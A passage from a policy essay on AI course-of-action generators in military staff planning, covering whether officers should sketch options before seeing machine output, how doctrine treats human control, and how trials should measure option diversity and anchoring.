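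Officers could comply with a rule to sketch first by drawing something worthless, just as staffs already write throwaway options. Asking one planner, chosen at random, to brief a sketch to the commander would discourage this. Wilcox and Metcalf also consider step-by-step rules unhelpful while the technology is changing fast. This is a fair criticism of rules about particular prompts or products, but a rule to sketch first would not need rewriting when a better model arrived.

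A delayed display would enforce the same order through software. The generator would start work immediately but hide its options until each planner had entered an option of their own. Researchers have locked or hidden AI output in this way in experiments on medical diagnosis and idea generation, but no publicly described COA generator appears to have the feature. The delay would need an emergency override and a record of how often people used it.

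A log of who proposed what, like the one Thunderforge would need, would show whether the staff had followed the order of work. It should also note whether each author had already seen the machine's output. Umarova and colleagues traced the ideas in student essays to the writer or the AI, so such a log is possible, but it can't prevent fixation.

A headquarters can also limit what the software contributes early in planning. Atkinson presents a wargame design in which a language model invents developments and consequences before the players commit themselves, but may not recommend actions or rank options. During mission analysis, a staff could similarly let a tool describe what might go wrong at the river but not recommend where to cross.

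The 3rd Mobile Brigade's captains want units to write limits on AI into their standard procedures before they come under operational pressure. They also advise staffs to assume that connections will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools. Regular practice at writing options unaided would serve both purposes.

### What doctrine and policy say about order

Published US and allied doctrine appears to leave the order of work open. Current rules and principles mostly concern human control, responsibility and approval, and humans can keep all three even if a machine writes every option.

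US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires human control of lethal force, although Breaking Defense notes that it has major loopholes. A COA generator does not fire weapons, so an officer can read its plans first without breaking that rule. The Pentagon has also adopted five principles for AI, which CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* lists as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A log of who proposed each option would fit the principle of traceability, but the listed principles do not require one.

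Army doctrine describes planning as commander-driven and staff-supported. The captains, writing for the Modern War Institute, take this to mean that people should develop the courses of action. Another reader could take it to allow the commander to direct a machine that develops them. The captains also write that FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual, will eventually need a chapter on AI-enabled staff processes.

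Even the captains' proposed rule is mainly about approval. It would ban AI from writing the commander's intent, the decisive operation and certain other products "without explicit human validation". A staff could comply by having AI generate a plan and an officer validate it, which is the opposite of what the brigade did. A unit that wants its planners to write first should say so.

Allied writing also emphasises human authority. The Royal Australian Air Force's summary of a coalition trial of AI battle planning stresses shorter timelines "without removing human authority". Gallitelli, an Italian Army officer, wants armed forces to treat AI as a tool that doesn't make the final decision. Neither source is doctrine, and a commander could satisfy both by choosing from a list of AI-generated options.

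Scale AI has called for new joint doctrine on human-machine command, which the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would sponsor and the Joint Staff's J-7 directorate would lead. It wants experiments with course-of-action generation to continue in the meantime. The company sells such tools and would benefit from their wider adoption, but doctrine would be a sensible place to settle the order of work, and commanders can set their own rule until it does.

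### What a test should measure

CSIS recommends "uplift studies" and Scale AI proposes wargame comparisons, both of which test the same task with and without AI. A test of the order of work needs more groups. One group of teams would plan without the tool, a second would see the tool's options first, and a third would write its own options before seeing the tool's. In a fourth, officers and software would work separately until a fixed time. Organisers should assign teams at random and give them all the same scenario, staff size and deadline. Every group with the tool should use the same version.

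CSIS suggests measuring decision time saved, errors reduced and mission reliability under uncertainty. None of these measures would show whether a staff had overlooked a good option. Judges who don't know which team wrote each plan should therefore count how many substantially different approaches each team produced, and how many of those pass the tests of suitability, feasibility and acceptability. They should also measure how closely the human options resemble the machine's. They should count both the first sketches and the options that reach the commander, because a staff could sketch a varied set and then discard everything unusual.

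The claim that reviewers catch what is missing needs a separate test. Experts could agree beforehand on five sound ways to cross a river. Reviewers would then read three generated plans that contain several deliberate errors and leave out two of the five approaches. Counting the errors and missing approaches they find would show whether they notice omissions as well as they notice errors.

Organisers should include checking and correction in planning time and report it in both person-hours and elapsed hours. They could also record where planners look, as Price and colleagues did, to see whether a generator draws attention away from the map. To test how well planners understand their plan, organisers could switch off the software, announce that the enemy has destroyed a bridge, and ask each team to adapt.

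Such a trial would have to be larger than the staff-college experiments so far. Because officers in a team influence each other, the number of teams matters more than the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two groups, a trial needs about 17 teams in each. Four groups would need 68 teams, or 204 officers in teams of three. Richards and Arrington propose designating one headquarters as a testbed for new staff designs. Conditions there would be realistic, but a single headquarters would need to repeat each order across many planning problems to produce meaningful results.

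The results would also become outdated. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that evidence about an AI agent can go out of date even without an announced change to the agent. They added that an operator's presence alone doesn't prove human oversight. They did not assess human supervision, partly because doing so requires experiments on people. A trial of the order of work would be such an experiment, and armed forces would have to repeat at least part of it when the software changed.
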